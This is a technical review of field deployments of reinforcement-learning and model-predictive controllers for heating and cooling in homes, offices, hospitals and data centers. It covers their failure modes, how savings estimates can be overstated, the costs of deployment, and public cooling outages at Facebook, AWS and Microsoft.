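Both controllers planned how much power the heat pump and backup heaters should use, but the thermostat accepted only temperatures, in steps of half a degree. The software therefore rounded the indoor temperature it expected an hour later and sent that as the setpoint. If the plan was to warm the house from 19.0 to 19.2 °C, the thermostat received 19.0 and might add no extra heat.

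The thermostat also used its own sensor, which measured only the air around it. The controllers used the temperature in the return duct, which carries air from the whole house back to the equipment. The air near the thermostat often reached the setpoint before the rest of the house was warm, and the thermostat then stopped the heating. As a result, the house used less energy than the controller had planned, and Ibex-RL's training data paired its plans with temperatures that those plans had not produced.

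By the end of the month, several of the learned numbers made little sense. The estimated effect of sunshine had become negative, which would mean that sunshine cooled the house. The weight on heat-pump energy had fallen to zero, so the planning formula ignored the energy the pump used. Mulayim and colleagues have no clear explanation for the zero weight. RL still saved energy, but part of the saving may have been accidental, because the thermostat cut the heating short.

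They credit the physical equation with keeping the behavior reasonable despite these errors. This is plausible because the equation still required indoor air to lose heat in cold weather and gain it from the heaters. Di Natale, Lian and colleagues (2022) make the same case for including physics in a model in *Lessons Learned from Data-Driven Building Control Experiments*. If a fitted model implies that heating cools a room, an optimizer can exploit the error and choose absurd commands.

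### How a reasonable setpoint turns on the backup heaters

The gap between setpoints and power is most expensive when the backup heaters are involved. They turn one unit of electricity into about one unit of heat, much less than the heat pump delivers. A setpoint that looks harmless can switch them on:

1. At 6 a.m. the occupants want 20 °C, and the house is at 18 °C. The controller sends 20 °C, which is within every limit.
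2. By the MPC's model, each degree of warming takes about 6.5 kWh of heat, so a rise of two degrees in an hour takes 13 kWh. The equipment must also replace the heat that the house is losing.
3. On a cold morning, replacing lost heat already takes up much of the heat pump's capacity.
4. The manufacturer's controls find the house well below its setpoint and turn on the backup heaters to close the gap.

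The learned controller cannot command the backup heaters or access the logic that turns them on. Its plan may have relied on the heat pump for all the heat.

On one of the warmer days, RL avoided this by setting the 6 a.m. target to 19.5 °C instead of 20. The half-degree difference is about 3.3 kWh of heat in that hour. Backup heaters would use 3.3 kWh of electricity to supply it, while a heat pump that delivered 2.5 units of heat per unit of electricity would use 1.3. The MPC's cost formula also added 80 cents for each kilowatt of the day's highest demand. If the backup heaters set a new peak, the extra demand could add about $2.60 to the calculated cost, compared with 50 cents for the energy.

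On a cold day that Mulayim and colleagues picked as an example, the constant setpoint turned the backup heaters on three times, while RL and MPC each turned them on once. Both learned controllers handled the problem fairly well. The problem comes from the size of the jump in setpoint, so a useful limit would cap how far the setpoint may rise in an hour, much as the Google server-floor experiment capped each change in fan speed. The controller would then have to start warming the house earlier. Restricting the setpoint to an allowed range would not have helped, because 20 °C is an acceptable temperature for a house.

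### Lost commands and false lessons

Failures in connections to outside software or in the measurement system interrupted RL five times, for about seven days in total. Each failure took between half a day and two days of a student's time to fix. The manufacturer's controls kept running the heat pump during these outages, so the house still had heat even though the thermostat received no new setpoints.

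A controller with a fixed model recovers from a lost command the next time it plans, but one that keeps learning can also train on a false record of what happened. For example, the program might send a setpoint of 20 °C just as the connection drops, leaving the thermostat at 18 °C while the house cools from 19.0 to 18.6 °C. If the program records its command as carried out, its data will include an hour in which the house cooled despite strong heating. The midnight update will then tend to underestimate the heaters' output or overestimate the heat loss, and the error will affect plans long after the connection is back.

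Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat and, if it does not match the one sent, leaving that hour out of the training data. This easy check would catch a lost command, but not a thermostat that accepts the setpoint and then stops the heating early, as theirs often did. To catch that, the program would have to compare the planned power with the measured power, which the house's meters already recorded.

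*Long-term experimental evaluation and comparison of advanced controls for HVAC systems* (Wang and Dong, 2024) compared reinforcement learning (RL) with two kinds of model predictive control (MPC) in a commercial test building. The best MPC controller saved slightly more energy than RL. Mulayim and colleagues report that failures here also often came from communication errors rather than the control algorithms. The quality of the surrounding software may therefore matter more for reliability than the choice between RL and MPC.

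In a test in an apartment in Dübendorf, Switzerland, the control system handled a lost connection well. Di Natale and colleagues let an RL program control the ceiling heating in one bedroom for about three days in February 2022, while an ordinary on-off controller ran a nearly identical bedroom next door. The connection failed for a few hours, and default controllers took over. The failure was very mild: the RL program had been saving energy by holding the room near the lowest permitted temperature, and it stopped doing so during the outage.

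### An operating room and a lecture hall

The same research group also tested learned controllers in places where discomfort matters more. In a hospital in Campo Grande, Brazil, an MPC program cooled two eye-surgery rooms and their waiting room for four days in November 2021. The surgery center was in regular use, and the program had to keep the rooms below 21 °C at all hours. It controlled the chilled-water valves directly instead of through a thermostat. This avoided the mismatch in the Indiana house but removed a layer of protection.

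*Experimental Data-Driven Model Predictive Control of a Hospital HVAC System* (Maddalena, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes the controller, which models each room with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction with an estimate of its uncertainty. The controller tightens the temperature limit when the uncertainty is high, much as BCOOLER did using the spread among its ten networks, but it needs far less data. Each room's model used at most about 300 data points, which the team picked from 748 hours of records. Some of those records came from moving the valves at random, as the Google experiment had moved its fans.

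The program could not change the ventilation, because the fans ran at constant speed and local rules required all the air to come from outdoors. A bad decision could make a room too warm, but the program could not cut a surgical team's fresh air to save energy.

Maddalena and colleagues also gave up some accuracy to make the program more dependable. This is usually worthwhile when it keeps plans from arriving late. Sunlight warmed one operating room noticeably, so the models at first included it. But the time needed to compute each plan then varied with the sunlight, and the project required steady computing times, so the team removed sunlight from all three models.

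A chiller fault occurred during the four days. A controller that only moves valves can't correct a fault like this, because no valve position can cool a room if the water supplied to the valve is warm. Hospital staff need an alarm for chiller faults that works whether or not the learned controller is running.

In a lecture hall in Switzerland that holds up to 200 people, the team ran another type of predictive controller, which plans directly from recorded data without fitting a separate model. An early version let the temperature leave its comfort limits at around 4 and 9 a.m. and then overheated the hall later in the morning. The earlier violations caused the overheating. Once the temperature is outside its limits, an optimizer may prioritize bringing it back over everything else and apply far more heat than necessary. A revised version, which planned for a range of possible weather instead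 of a single forecast, avoided both problems and worked consistently for 20 days, with outdoor temperatures from 15 to 29 °C.

Di Natale and colleagues judge comfort in all three buildings from temperature readings and mention no complaints or overrides. Khabbazi and colleagues recommend testing for at least a week, and only the lecture-hall test lasted that long. They prefer a month or more, and the longer tests support this preference, since two of the three complaints in Indiana came in the third week or later.

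### Five years in a Berkeley office

The longest of these deployments was at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Between 2020 and 2025, an MPC program controlled the heating and cooling on two floors of an office building for a total of 104 days, split into several periods, and the conventional rules were used the rest of the time. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* (Zanetti, Blum and colleagues, 2026) reports energy savings of about 40 percent or more. It also describes two events that the model had not allowed for.

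In one field test, a wildfire broke out nearby, and the facility operators closed the dampers that let in outside air. This was the right decision and the override worked, but the model predictive control (MPC) program kept planning as if outside air were available, and it malfunctioned. On a warm day, for example, such a program might leave the compressors off because its plan relies on cool night air. The team added a wildfire mode that sets both the minimum and the maximum outside air to zero.

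In this case, the override made the software's decisions worse because it changed one part of the system while the program kept control of the rest. When an operator takes over a single device, the program therefore needs either to read that device's new state or to hand over control of the whole system. A wildfire mode also needs a way to end, because shutting out smoke shuts out fresh air too.

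In the other, slower event, the program kept commanding three dead compressors to run at 100 percent, although their actual speed was zero. They had failed before the spring 2025 tests, leaving one of the four rooftop units with no cooling and another with half. After the team set the program's cooling limits to match the working equipment, it drew in cold outside air all night and kept the offices cooler through the next afternoon, but it overcooled some rooms.

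A person had to notice the broken compressors and change the limits, although Zanetti and colleagues present the episode as automated robustness. The program then found a good plan for the damaged system without anyone writing a new rule. Rooms overheated under the conventional rules during the same period. Software could also have detected the broken compressors by comparing each compressor's commanded speed with its measured speed.

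### The cost of watching

In Berkeley, live monitoring took considerable effort at first, but less as the team gained confidence and improved the error handling. In July 2025, they left the program unattended for most of an 11-day test, and occupants did not complain. But nobody had retuned the program for the new electricity prices, and it gave slightly less weight to temperature than in earlier tests, which lowered its energy use. It is easy to mistake a small loss of comfort like this for better efficiency.

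The amount of supervision that is affordable in a large office would be too expensive in a house. The first Berkeley project took 239 days of staff time, and the later ones took 88 and 27. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up their controllers in another home would take an engineer six days for RL and nine for MPC, and that a single day could cost more than $1,000, or several years of energy savings. They conclude that the labor per home has to fall almost to zero. With so little labor, nobody would read each home's logs, so the checks that students and engineers made by hand in these tests would have to be automatic.

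| Failure | Cause | Detection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| House too cold in the first days | Imitation left almost no weight on comfort | Simulated cold day before installation | Set the first weights from the reward |
| Occupants cold at the requested temperature | Schedule did not capture their needs | Survey or manual thermostat changes | Let occupants revise the schedule easily |
| Backup heaters switch on | Setpoint rises faster than the heat pump can follow | Separate power reading for the backup heaters | Smaller steps and an earlier start |
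| Heating stops early | Thermostat and controller use different sensors | Planned power compared with measured power | Include the thermostat in the model |
| False training data | Program records a lost command as carried out | Setpoint read back from the thermostat | Leave that hour out of training |
| Controller loses contact | Network or software fault | Missing signal, noticed on site | Local controller takes over |
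| Plan relies on outside air that is shut off | Operators closed the dampers | Damper position compared with the plan | Special mode, or full return to the old rules |
| Plan relies on broken compressors | Cooling limits not updated after a fault | Commanded speed compared with actual speed | Match the limits to the working equipment |

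## Reviews of field tests and independent measurements

The Indiana house and the Berkeley office both appear in a collection of 206 tests that Khabbazi and colleagues drew from 104 peer-reviewed papers, 24 on homes and 80 on commercial buildings. Only about 4 percent of the 2,892 papers they found on MPC and RL for heating and cooling described a physical test, and 45 of the 206 tests took place in laboratories, which usually had no occupants. The reviewers had to ask researchers for information missing from 45 of the 104 papers, and the papers did not report how long eight of the commercial tests lasted.

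Khabbazi and colleagues judge that 71 percent of the papers used methods that may have made their savings estimates unreliable. They looked at how the baseline was set in each test, how much of the building was controlled and how long the test ran. The same choices affect how much can be learned about safety from a test.

### How a field test can overstate savings

A saving is the difference between the energy a building used and the energy it would have used under the old controller in the same weather. Researchers can't observe the second amount, so in 54 of the tests they calculated it with a computer model of the building. The errors of such models are often as large as the 10 to 20 percent that advanced control typically saves.

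Suppose a building uses 90 kWh in a day under a learned controller and would have used 100 under the old one. If the model overestimates the old controller's use by 10 percent, it gives 110 kWh, and the reported saving is 18 percent instead of 10. If it underestimates by 10 percent, the reported saving is zero. Such errors would roughly cancel over many studies if they were random, but researchers tune the models by hand, and Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that researchers under pressure to publish impressive results can unconsciously favor a wasteful baseline. Tests with simulated baselines did report higher average savings, but there were too few of them for a reliable statistical comparison.

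A safety comparison against a simulated baseline may make the old control method look more dependable than it was. The learned controller has to deal with stuck valves and lost data, but the simulation of the old one usually includes neither.

Reported energy savings averaged 27 percent in commercial tests that controlled only part of a building and 13 percent in those that controlled the whole building, a statistically significant difference. In homes, the averages were nearly the same, at 25 and 23 percent. Khabbazi and colleagues think the partial-building commercial tests did not account for heat that flowed in from neighboring rooms.

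A building with two equal zones shows how this could happen. Both zones are at 21 °C, and it is 1 °C outside. Each zone loses 0.1 kW to the outdoors per degree of temperature difference, and the wall between the zones conducts heat at the same rate. The learned controller runs only zone A and lowers its temperature to 18 °C.

| | Both zones at 21 °C | Zone A at 18 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Heating in zone A | 2.0 kW | 1.4 kW |
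| Heating in zone B | 2.0 kW | 2.3 kW |
| Whole building | 4.0 kW | 3.7 kW |

Zone A now loses 1.7 kW to the outdoors but receives 0.3 kW through the wall, so its heaters supply only 1.4 kW. A study that metered zone A alone would report a saving of 30 percent. But zone B's heaters must replace the heat lost through the wall, so the building saves only 7.5 percent. If the controller ran both zones at 18 °C, no heat would cross the wall, each zone would need 1.7 kW, and the saving would be 15 percent, half the figure measured in zone A alone.

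The neighboring zone also makes mistakes look milder. If the learned controller shut off zone A's heating, heat from zone B would keep zone A at about 11 °C, provided that B's heaters could supply 3 kW. With the heating off in both zones, the temperature would fall toward 1 °C. A test on a few rooms can therefore underestimate how bad a failure would be in the whole building.

The heat flow may not explain the entire gap between 27 and 13 percent, because researchers who can choose a few rooms or a single floor may pick the ones where the old controls waste the most energy.

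Heat stored in walls, floors and furniture can make a controller look more efficient in a short test than it is. Suppose a building normally needs 200 kWh of heating a day, and its structure and contents release 50 kWh for each degree they cool. A learned controller that is no more efficient than the old one lets them cool by 1 °C during a three-day test. The heating system then uses 550 kWh instead of 600, an apparent saving of 8 percent. If the old controller has to reheat them during its own three-day test, it uses 650 kWh, and the apparent saving grows to 15 percent. Over a month of uninterrupted control, the same 50 kWh would be less than 1 percent of the total.

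Average cost savings in homes were 57 percent in tests shorter than a week and 22 percent in longer ones. Short tests also varied more. In one study of nine houses in Oklahoma and Florida, with tests of 2 to 24 days, energy savings ranged from −30 to 91 percent. Some of the high averages may therefore come from selective publication, since researchers are more likely to write up short tests that happen to show high savings.

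The stored-heat effect persists even in a long trial if the two controllers keep alternating, because the structure can cool and warm again at every switch. If they alternated weekly, the building in the example would use 1,350 kWh one week and 1,450 the next, a false saving of 7 percent however many months the trial lasted. The review counts the Berkeley office as a 31-day test, but its controllers alternated weekly. Discarding the first few days after each switch would reduce the error.

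For safety, the main weakness of a short test is that it can capture only a few events. A week without a violation is still consistent with a violation rate of one every two or three days. The week may also not include a heat wave, sensor failure or holiday.

### The tests that remain

Khabbazi and colleagues removed the 54 tests with simulated baselines, 70 that controlled small areas, 13 that lasted less than a week and 16 with incomplete reports. That left 53 tests from 30 papers. They averaged the savings with the formula

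S = (s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …) / (d₁ + d₂ + …),

where s is the percentage saved in each test and d is the number of days it lasted. A five-day test that saved 60 percent and a 100-day test that saved 10 percent would average 12 percent, not 35.

By this measure, the remaining tests cut energy costs on average by 16 percent in homes and 13 percent in commercial buildings, and energy use by 22 percent in homes and 15 percent in commercial buildings. These averages are more believable than most single studies' headline figures, and they are large enough to matter to a building owner. They fit reasonably well with the 9 and 13 percent that Google and Trane measured in a trial that alternated controllers daily, which is included in the review. One of the longest tests ran an RL controller for a year in a mixed-use building in Nashville and reported energy savings of 13 to 14 percent.

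The filtered averages still come only from published tests, and the home figures are based on nine papers. The reviewers had also conducted 21 field studies, several in the Indiana house, so they were partly assessing their own work. Their strict filters and attention to costs suggest that this did not make them lenient. *What have we learned from field demonstrations of advanced commercial HVAC control?* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier review by much the same group, covered 36 papers and found that reported savings tended to be lower in longer tests and whole-building tests.

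### Measurements by outside evaluators

Most of these results come from the people who built the controllers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory independently checked Predictive Energy Optimization, a commercial service from BuildingIQ. The software fits a model to a building's past data, forecasts its power use for the next 24 hours and sends new temperature setpoints to the BMS. Where it cannot set room temperatures, it adjusts the temperature and pressure of the supply air. According to project slides published by the Department of Energy (2016), the goal was to cut heating and cooling energy by 12 to 25 percent at 14 sites, and the target for the laboratory to verify was 10 percent.

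Berkeley Lab's *BuildingIQ Technology Field Validation* (2018) describes a test in which evaluators switched HVAC optimization software on and off every week for 7 to 15 months. *Field evaluation of performance of HVAC optimization system in commercial buildings* (Granderson et al., 2018) reports savings of 0 to 9 percent at an office, a courthouse, a hospital and a high school, all below the 10 percent target. Occupants' comfort did not change.

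The software worked best where the equipment was in good condition and the conventional controls left room for improvement. Granderson and colleagues warn that it may add little where a building already follows the best hand-written rules. The baseline at the Berkeley office changed considerably between tests. In 2020, its rooftop fans ran at nearly constant speed and without an occupancy schedule. Zanetti and colleagues report that after the first MPC tests, the facilities staff used what they had learned to add schedules and pressure adjustments to the conventional rules. MPC still saved about 45 percent compared with these better rules. By then, however, it could also start and stop the rooftop units at night, so the two sets of tests don't show how much the new rules alone achieved.

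Owners may want to know whether to buy a learned controller or improve their existing rules, but the evidence for improved rules is also limited. Deshpande, Casillas and colleagues write in *Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)* that most earlier studies of ASHRAE's recommended control sequences relied on simulations, which leave out the difficulties of implementing the sequences in a real building.

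The US General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, commissioned another outside evaluation. In *Field Validation of a Building Operating System Platform*, Pachuta, Dean and colleagues (2022) studied the product Nantum at four sites. Nantum counts the people entering and leaving, then uses machine learning to decide when to start the air-handler fans each morning and when to slow them at midday and the end of the day.

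The team planned to measure the savings, but the COVID-19 pandemic emptied the buildings, and new guidance required the fans to run for two hours before and after working hours. A chiller plant also failed at the courthouse in Austin, Texas. The team therefore estimated the savings in a simulation, based on the times when the vendor's software would have started and slowed the fans. The estimated savings were 5.1 percent of the energy used by a federal building in Dallas, 11 percent at the Austin courthouse and 8 percent of the energy used by some of the fans at a third site. These figures are weaker evidence than a test that runs the learned controller in a real building and compares its energy use with a simulated baseline, because the controller's performance was simulated too. The team also dropped its planned study of occupant satisfaction.

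In the Dallas simulation, starting the fans later unexpectedly raised peak electricity demand on hot days. The building had less time to cool its walls and floors before people arrived, so the chillers had to work harder in the afternoon. Total energy use also rose in July, August and September, partly because the building had an oversized chiller that ran inefficiently at night whether or not the fans were on. The program had minimized energy use during startup without considering the later peak. The final schedule left out the delayed starts for those three months.

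The nearly empty offices exposed another weakness. One staff member said the system cut back the fans at the wrong time around midday because six of the 30 people in the building had left. In a full building, a 20 percent drop might have meant that lunch had begun. A program that learned from normal occupancy can misread such a small crowd, even if its sensors count everyone correctly.

After using the product, 20 of 21 focus-group participants said they would keep its displays of building data, but only 10 would keep its automatic control. One participant would not use it in a building with a laboratory, where the wrong temperature or humidity could ruin an experiment. Pachuta and colleagues report that operators in both government and private buildings are often reluctant to hand over control. They recommend choosing future sites with willing staff and no major equipment problems. This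 is sensible advice for a successful installation, but later evaluations may then leave out the buildings where a learned controller is most likely to cause trouble.

### What a deployment costs

The federal trial also showed that fees can exceed savings. In Dallas, the subscription cost $25,311 a year and the estimated energy savings were $7,343. In Austin, the figures were $25,100 and $23,822. Installation cost another $37,000 to $43,000 at each site. Fees exceeded savings partly because local energy prices were low. At the average price for federal buildings, the Austin installation would have paid for itself in just under five years.

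Research papers rarely give enough information for even this simple calculation. All 104 papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed described benefits of the controller, but only 13 gave any information about its costs or the work involved in running it. The most detailed figures are for the first Berkeley project, which took 239 person-days: 70 for preparation and data, 79 for models, 30 for the control software and 60 for installation, testing and maintenance.

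At $1,000 a day, that labor would cost $239,000. The controller served 65,000 square feet, and energy costs average about $1.47 per square foot a year across the 504 federal buildings in Pachuta and colleagues' analysis. At that rate, the energy bill for the Berkeley space would be about $96,000 a year, and saving 13 percent of the entire bill would take 19 years to cover the labor cost. A company would reuse much of the work, so this is close to a worst case. At the Indiana house, the first MPC deployment took 190 engineer-days, 40 of them on tasks that every new home would require. For the BuildingIQ software, Khabbazi and colleagues report up to three days of staff time for installation, approvals, troubleshooting and monitoring, though that probably excludes the vendor's engineering.

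Cutting these costs can also remove safeguards. In a small commercial building in New York, researchers spent $975 on equipment for the controller and $7,330 on instruments to measure its results. An ordinary customer would probably not buy the measuring instruments, but some of them could also reveal that a thermostat is ending the heating early or that a compressor has stopped. The cheaper installation may therefore save the same energy but make faults harder to find.

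Companies that sell building-monitoring software traditionally report problems and leave the staff to operate the equipment. With MPC, the company's software operates the equipment, and some of the risk moves from the building owner to the company. Zanetti and colleagues say the lack of a clear business and liability model for this change is an obstacle to wider use. Responsibility for monitoring may also be unclear if nobody has settled who pays for damage.

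### A randomized trial of smart thermostats

Smart thermostats need far less labor than the research systems, and their makers advertise large savings. Ecobee has claimed savings of up to 23 percent on heating and cooling costs, compared with a home kept at a constant temperature. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) tested another brand in 1,379 California homes, using electricity and gas data from an 18-month period.

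Half of the households were randomly assigned to receive a free, professionally installed Honeywell thermostat, while the others kept their old ones. An app let people change the temperature remotely and compared their settings with those of similar homes. The thermostat learned how quickly the house warmed and cooled so that it could time changes between setpoints, but the household set the schedule. It was therefore a much simpler learned controller than the one in the Indiana house.

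Of the homes assigned a thermostat, 73 percent got one, because some households declined and some installations failed. Brandon and colleagues based their estimate on the random assignment rather than on which homes had the device, because households that accept a thermostat may differ from those that refuse one. If the assigned group had used 1 percent less energy than the control group, for example, the effect per installed thermostat would have been about 1.4 percent.

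Engineering estimates used by utilities had predicted that these homes would save 1.3 percent of their total electricity and 4.0 percent of their total gas. In the trial, electricity use fell by 0.09 percent and gas use rose by 1.7 percent, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The thermostats also made almost no difference at particular hours, in extreme weather or when the grid was under strain.

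Brandon and colleagues attribute the result to people overriding their own schedules. In records from 372 of the homes, people did this nearly 1.7 times a day on average, usually choosing a setting that used more energy. When the researchers compared only the households that chose efficient settings with the control group, they found savings similar to the engineering predictions.

The evidence on overrides is weaker than the trial itself, as Brandon and colleagues acknowledge. They sorted the households by behavior after the thermostats were installed, so the comparison was no longer random. A family that chooses a cool house in winter might have used less gas with any thermostat. They also had no records of the settings in the control homes, where people may have adjusted their old thermostats just as often. Most of the override records come from the first half-year in Northern California.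 The trial is strong evidence that this thermostat did not save energy in these homes. Overrides are a plausible reason, but the trial does not prove that they removed the savings.

An override that wastes energy can still protect the occupants. The records of temperature changes do not include the reason for each change, so someone may have been ill, come home early or just liked a warmer room. Blocking such changes, as some utility programs have done during high demand, might save more energy, but it would take away the easiest way for people to correct a bad setpoint.

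The number of overrides is therefore hard to use as a warning signal without the reasons for them. At this trial's rate, a thousand homes would produce about 1,700 overrides a day, nearly all of them probably harmless. A fault that made ten houses too cold could easily go unnoticed in the total. The count would be more useful if an app asked for a reason, with choices such as "too cold" or "home early", or if each home were compared with its own usual rate.

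### Missing safety records

Another review, *Machine Learning for Energy Management in Buildings* (2025), covers 73 real deployments published between January 2015 and March 2025, including some that controlled batteries, lighting and car chargers. It similarly found that MPC was the most common method and that RL tests remained small because of concerns about stability and the amount of data needed. RL teams usually trained their controllers on past data or in a simulator before connecting them to a building. One controller blocked unsafe setpoints before choosing among the rest, and another retrained itself when its rewards began to fall.

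The review does not show how often such protections were needed. The reviewers recorded the same items for every deployment, including the algorithm, baseline, performance measures, building type, climate and length of the test, but not safety events, overrides or whether the owner later abandoned the system. Khabbazi and colleagues likewise ask researchers to report electricity prices, building properties, climate and the type of control in future studies, but not failures. Readers therefore cannot calculate a failure rate from either review, even though together they cover most of the published field tests.

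The selection criteria for the 73 deployments make it more likely that failures are missing. Apart from very recent work, a paper needed at least ten citations, and the reviewers excluded technical reports and theses. A controller that staff switched off after three weeks is unlikely to produce a well-cited journal article. Such cases can become public almost by accident. For example, courthouse staff in St. Louis stopped using an optimizer because they feared it would damage the chillers, and the case appears in Hail and colleagues' report on a different courthouse.

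Failures can also go unnoticed in published studies because energy research mostly reports averages. If a room is 5 °C too warm for two hours in a 30-day test, its average temperature rises by only 0.014 °C, and the energy saving might even improve. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are even harder to detect. If an engineer intervenes just before a chiller trips, the data may show an ordinary hour.

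The BuildingIQ evaluation came closer to a safety study than most. Besides checking temperatures and humidity, Berkeley Lab compared the number of trouble calls in the facility logs when the software was on and when it was off. This takes little extra work because many buildings already keep such logs, and it gives a baseline for complaints as well as for energy. Researchers could count alarms, equipment trips and manual overrides in the same way. Without the figures for the old controls, they couldn't tell whether ten alarms in a month was normal or a serious problem.

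Such a study should also group results by the controller scheduled to run, as the thermostat trial did with its households. Suppose a learned controller is scheduled for 100 days and saves 12 percent on 90 of them, but staff remove it at the start of the other ten, and those days save nothing. If the researchers drop those ten days, they report a saving of 12 percent and no failures. Keeping them lowers the saving to about 11 percent and shows that staff took back control on one day in ten.

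## Reported failures of automated building and cooling control

Field studies rarely count failures, so evidence must also come from news reports and the reviews that companies publish after outages. A web search in December 2026 found no public report of a learned controller causing an outage, damage or injury in a working building or data center. The search was brief and may have missed a case, and it does not count problems during experiments, such as the cold first days in the Indiana house. But ordinary automation has failed publicly several times, and a learned controller can fail in the same ways because it depends on the same chillers, sensors and fallback rules.

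### Why an empty record proves little

The best incident records are confidential. Uptime Institute, which surveys and certifies data centers, tracks outages through public reports, its own surveys and a database of incidents that operators share under non-disclosure agreements. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) rates the accuracy of the database as good or very good and that of public reports as poor. Uptime collected only 122 public reports worldwide in 2025, and such reports mainly cover big outages and interruptions to consumer services. In May 2026, for example, overheating at a northern Virginia site of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, made the news because it took the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offline (The Next Web, *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia*). AWS lists only seven public summaries of major failures between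 August 2019 and October 2025.

An outage report may not show that a learned controller was the cause. Uptime's annual survey asks operators to choose the primary cause of their latest outage from a list that includes power, cooling, network and fire. An operator whose learned controller had overheated a hall would probably choose "cooling". *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that few organizations have used AI built for data centers, and that those that have are reluctant to share their results for fear of helping competitors.

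Failures of learned controllers could easily escape public notice, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose these controllers cool 200 data centers for a year, and each site has a serious cooling failure once every 50 years on average, so about four failures are expected. If the press reports one failure in ten and identifies the controller in half of those reports, the expected number of public cases is 0.2, and the chance of seeing none is 82 percent. If the controllers failed five times as often, causing about 20 failures, the chance of seeing none would still be 37 percent.

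The public record is better evidence about the largest failures. If a learned controller had shut down a major cloud region for a day, customers would have demanded an explanation, and the cause would probably have come out. Some failures may also go unreported because safeguards returned the plant to its old rules in time to prevent an outage. Learned controllers have therefore probably not been causing frequent disasters, but nobody can estimate from the public record how often they misbehave.

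The four failures below involved ordinary automation or manual operation. None of the published accounts of them mentions machine learning.

### A cloud inside Facebook's data center, 2011

Facebook's data center in Prineville, Oregon, opened in early 2011 without chillers. It drew in outside air to cool the servers and sprayed water into that air when it needed more cooling. Open Compute Project's *Learning Lessons at the Prineville Data Center* (2011), from the project through which Facebook shared its designs, gives an unusually full account of what went wrong that summer:

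1. In late June, the temperature and humidity outdoors began to change rapidly, and the control signal for outside air began responding.
2. An error in the sequence of operations drove the signal to zero, which closed the outside-air dampers completely.
3. The fans then sent the servers' hot, dry exhaust back to the cold aisles.
4. The spray system reacted to the hot, dry air by running at 100 percent.
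5. The air supplied to the servers rose above 80 °F, with a relative humidity above 95 percent.

Evaporating water cools air but also makes it more humid. Normally the exhaust carried the moisture outdoors, but with the dampers closed, the moisture stayed in the building. At 80 °F and 95 percent humidity, water condenses on any surface colder than about 78 °F, and the concrete floor was cold enough. Jay Parikh, a Facebook vice president, recalled being told by phone that "there's a cloud in the data center", according to Gizmodo's *Facebook's Data Center Humidity "Challenge" Was Indoor Rain*. Many servers rebooted, and a few shut down because their power supplies failed.

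Maintenance staff responded by increasing the airflow, which probably caused some of the damage. Facebook's engineers later put a server in a test chamber at up to 97 percent humidity and warmed the air from 15 to 30 °C in ten minutes. Water began to form on unheated parts of the power supply after about six minutes, but the circuit board stayed dry because it was warm. The engineers concluded that the stronger airflow had very likely blown droplets from the cables and connectors into the power supplies.

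Increasing airflow is usually the right response to hot servers, so a program that had learned this from ordinary records would probably have made the same mistake. Supply airflow is also the only setting that Meta (formerly Facebook) lets its learned controller adjust. A simulator would have to model condensation as well as air temperature to predict this failure.

Facebook corrected the sequence and reconsidered the minimum setting for outside air, so that the dampers could no longer close completely. It also changed the alarms to warn staff when the weather began to shift and coated parts of the power supplies' circuit boards to protect them from moisture. The minimum setting is an action constraint that would also prevent a learned controller from closing the dampers completely.

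The fault at Prineville was in the sequence of operations, the control rules that most learned controllers fall back on when something goes wrong. These rules had run the building for months before the weather exposed the error. A company that relies on its old rules as a fallback therefore needs to test them in conditions where they have not yet been used, including those a learned controller might create.

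### A fail-safe that shut the cooling down, 2019

In August 2019, an automatic fallback failed at an AWS data center in Tokyo. According to The Stack's *AWS outage halts Coinbase trades*, a bug in a third-party cooling control system caused "excessive interactions" between the system and the equipment, which eventually took the control system offline. The cooling equipment was supposed to run at maximum until the controls came back, but in one data center it shut down instead.

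The engineers' second option, a "purge" mode that should have quickly blown the hot air out of the building, also failed. Servers began to power off as they overheated, and engineers had to check the equipment by hand. According to AWS's status notice, which the software company Elastic reposted in *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1*, the first servers shut down at 8:36 p.m. Pacific time and the chillers came back at 11:21 p.m.

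AWS had redundant cooling systems, but the control fault disabled several of them at once. If a hall has two cooling units that each fail on one day in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. But if both depend on a controller that fails on one day in 1,000 and stops them when it does, the hall loses all its cooling about ten times as often. A third unit on the same controller would hardly help, because the same fault would stop it too.

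A learned controller that commands every machine in a plant could create the same kind of shared weakness. The heartbeat check in Google's patent application is a sound protection against a lost connection, but Tokyo also had a planned response to losing its controls. Engineers can test such a response by disconnecting the controller on a cool day, with staff present, and checking what each machine does.

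### Chillers that would not restart, 2023

On August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a group of Microsoft data centers in Sydney. The voltage dipped, and chillers shut down across the site. Some restarted automatically, but 13 did not, and staff had to go up to the roofs and restart them by hand. Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels* quotes Microsoft's review of the outage at length and gives these times, in UTC:

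| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:41 | The voltage dips and chillers shut down |
| 10:30 | Customers begin to have problems |
| 11:34 | Staff begin shutting down the remaining equipment in two halls |
| 12:12 | The chillers are running again |
| 13:30 | The halls are back within their temperature limits |
| 15:10 | All the equipment has power again |
| 22:40 | Most services have recovered |

The staff went from one data center to the next. By the time they reached the last five chillers, the water in the pipes was so hot that a built-in protection against damage kept the chillers from starting. These five were among seven chillers serving two halls, which needed at least four. This is the problem with hot returning water that Cundall warns about.

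Some servers had already shut themselves down, and staff turned off the rest remotely. This removed the source of the heat and let the water cool. The chillers were running 38 minutes later, but Microsoft did not finish restoring services until September 3. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus when Azure went out* describes customers who lost service altogether because every copy of their data was on equipment that staff had turned off or heat had damaged.

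Early coverage emphasized that only three people were on site. Michael Hughes, who ran Microsoft's data center operations in the region, later explained that three was only the number of people available to reset chillers. Microsoft temporarily raised the night team from three to seven, but it concluded that three people would have been enough if they had started with the chillers serving the busiest halls. It has since adopted that order and changed the chiller software to fix the automatic restart.

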